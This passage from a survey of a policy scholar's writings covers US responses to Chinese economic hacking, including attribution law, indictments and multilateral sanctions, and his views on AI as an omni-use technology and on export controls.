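The international lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul have a good answer to some of Williams's doubts, and he reported it fairly. They argue that a hacked country needs clear evidence before it responds, but not certainty. On that view, the law can work even when China's institutions are hard to untangle. The 2015 promise may also have had some effect, because the volume of theft fell afterwards. But CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) shared Williams's view that the promise was frail and that its ambiguities had created a gray zone.

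Williams became more pessimistic about charging Chinese hackers. In the Hoover essay he thought the charges could send Beijing a useful message even though the hackers would probably never face trial. By December 2018, he and Jack Goldsmith were writing in Lawfare that the strategy had failed, and in his 2020 chapter he called it "a spectacular failure" by its publicly stated aims. He now wanted several countries to work together to identify hackers and impose sanctions. In July 2021 the United States and its allies jointly blamed China for a large attack on Microsoft's email software, but they announced no joint sanctions.

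### Artificial intelligence

Several of these works discuss AI, but none is mainly about it. *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* covers it most fully, as Williams's second example of the omni-use problem. He set aside the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, and discussed narrower systems. The image-recognition methods a social network uses can also pick out targets in drone footage. Companies make most of the advances, so governments find it very hard to separate commercial uses from military ones.

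He also described how an attacker can corrupt the data an AI system learns from, or design an input that the system will misread. These weaknesses become national security risks when governments use AI for military targeting or to defend their own computers.

Williams advised the United States to keep restrictions narrow, coordinate them with allies, and stay open to foreign researchers and investment. He worried that sweeping export controls on AI would push companies to move research abroad, and he cited R. David Edelman's warning that the controls would help Chinese competitors. In the Brookings chapter he added that the United States and China shared an interest in keeping autonomous weapons away from criminals and terrorists, and in learning what other countries mean by "human control" of them. He did not propose rules for how companies should build or test AI in these works.
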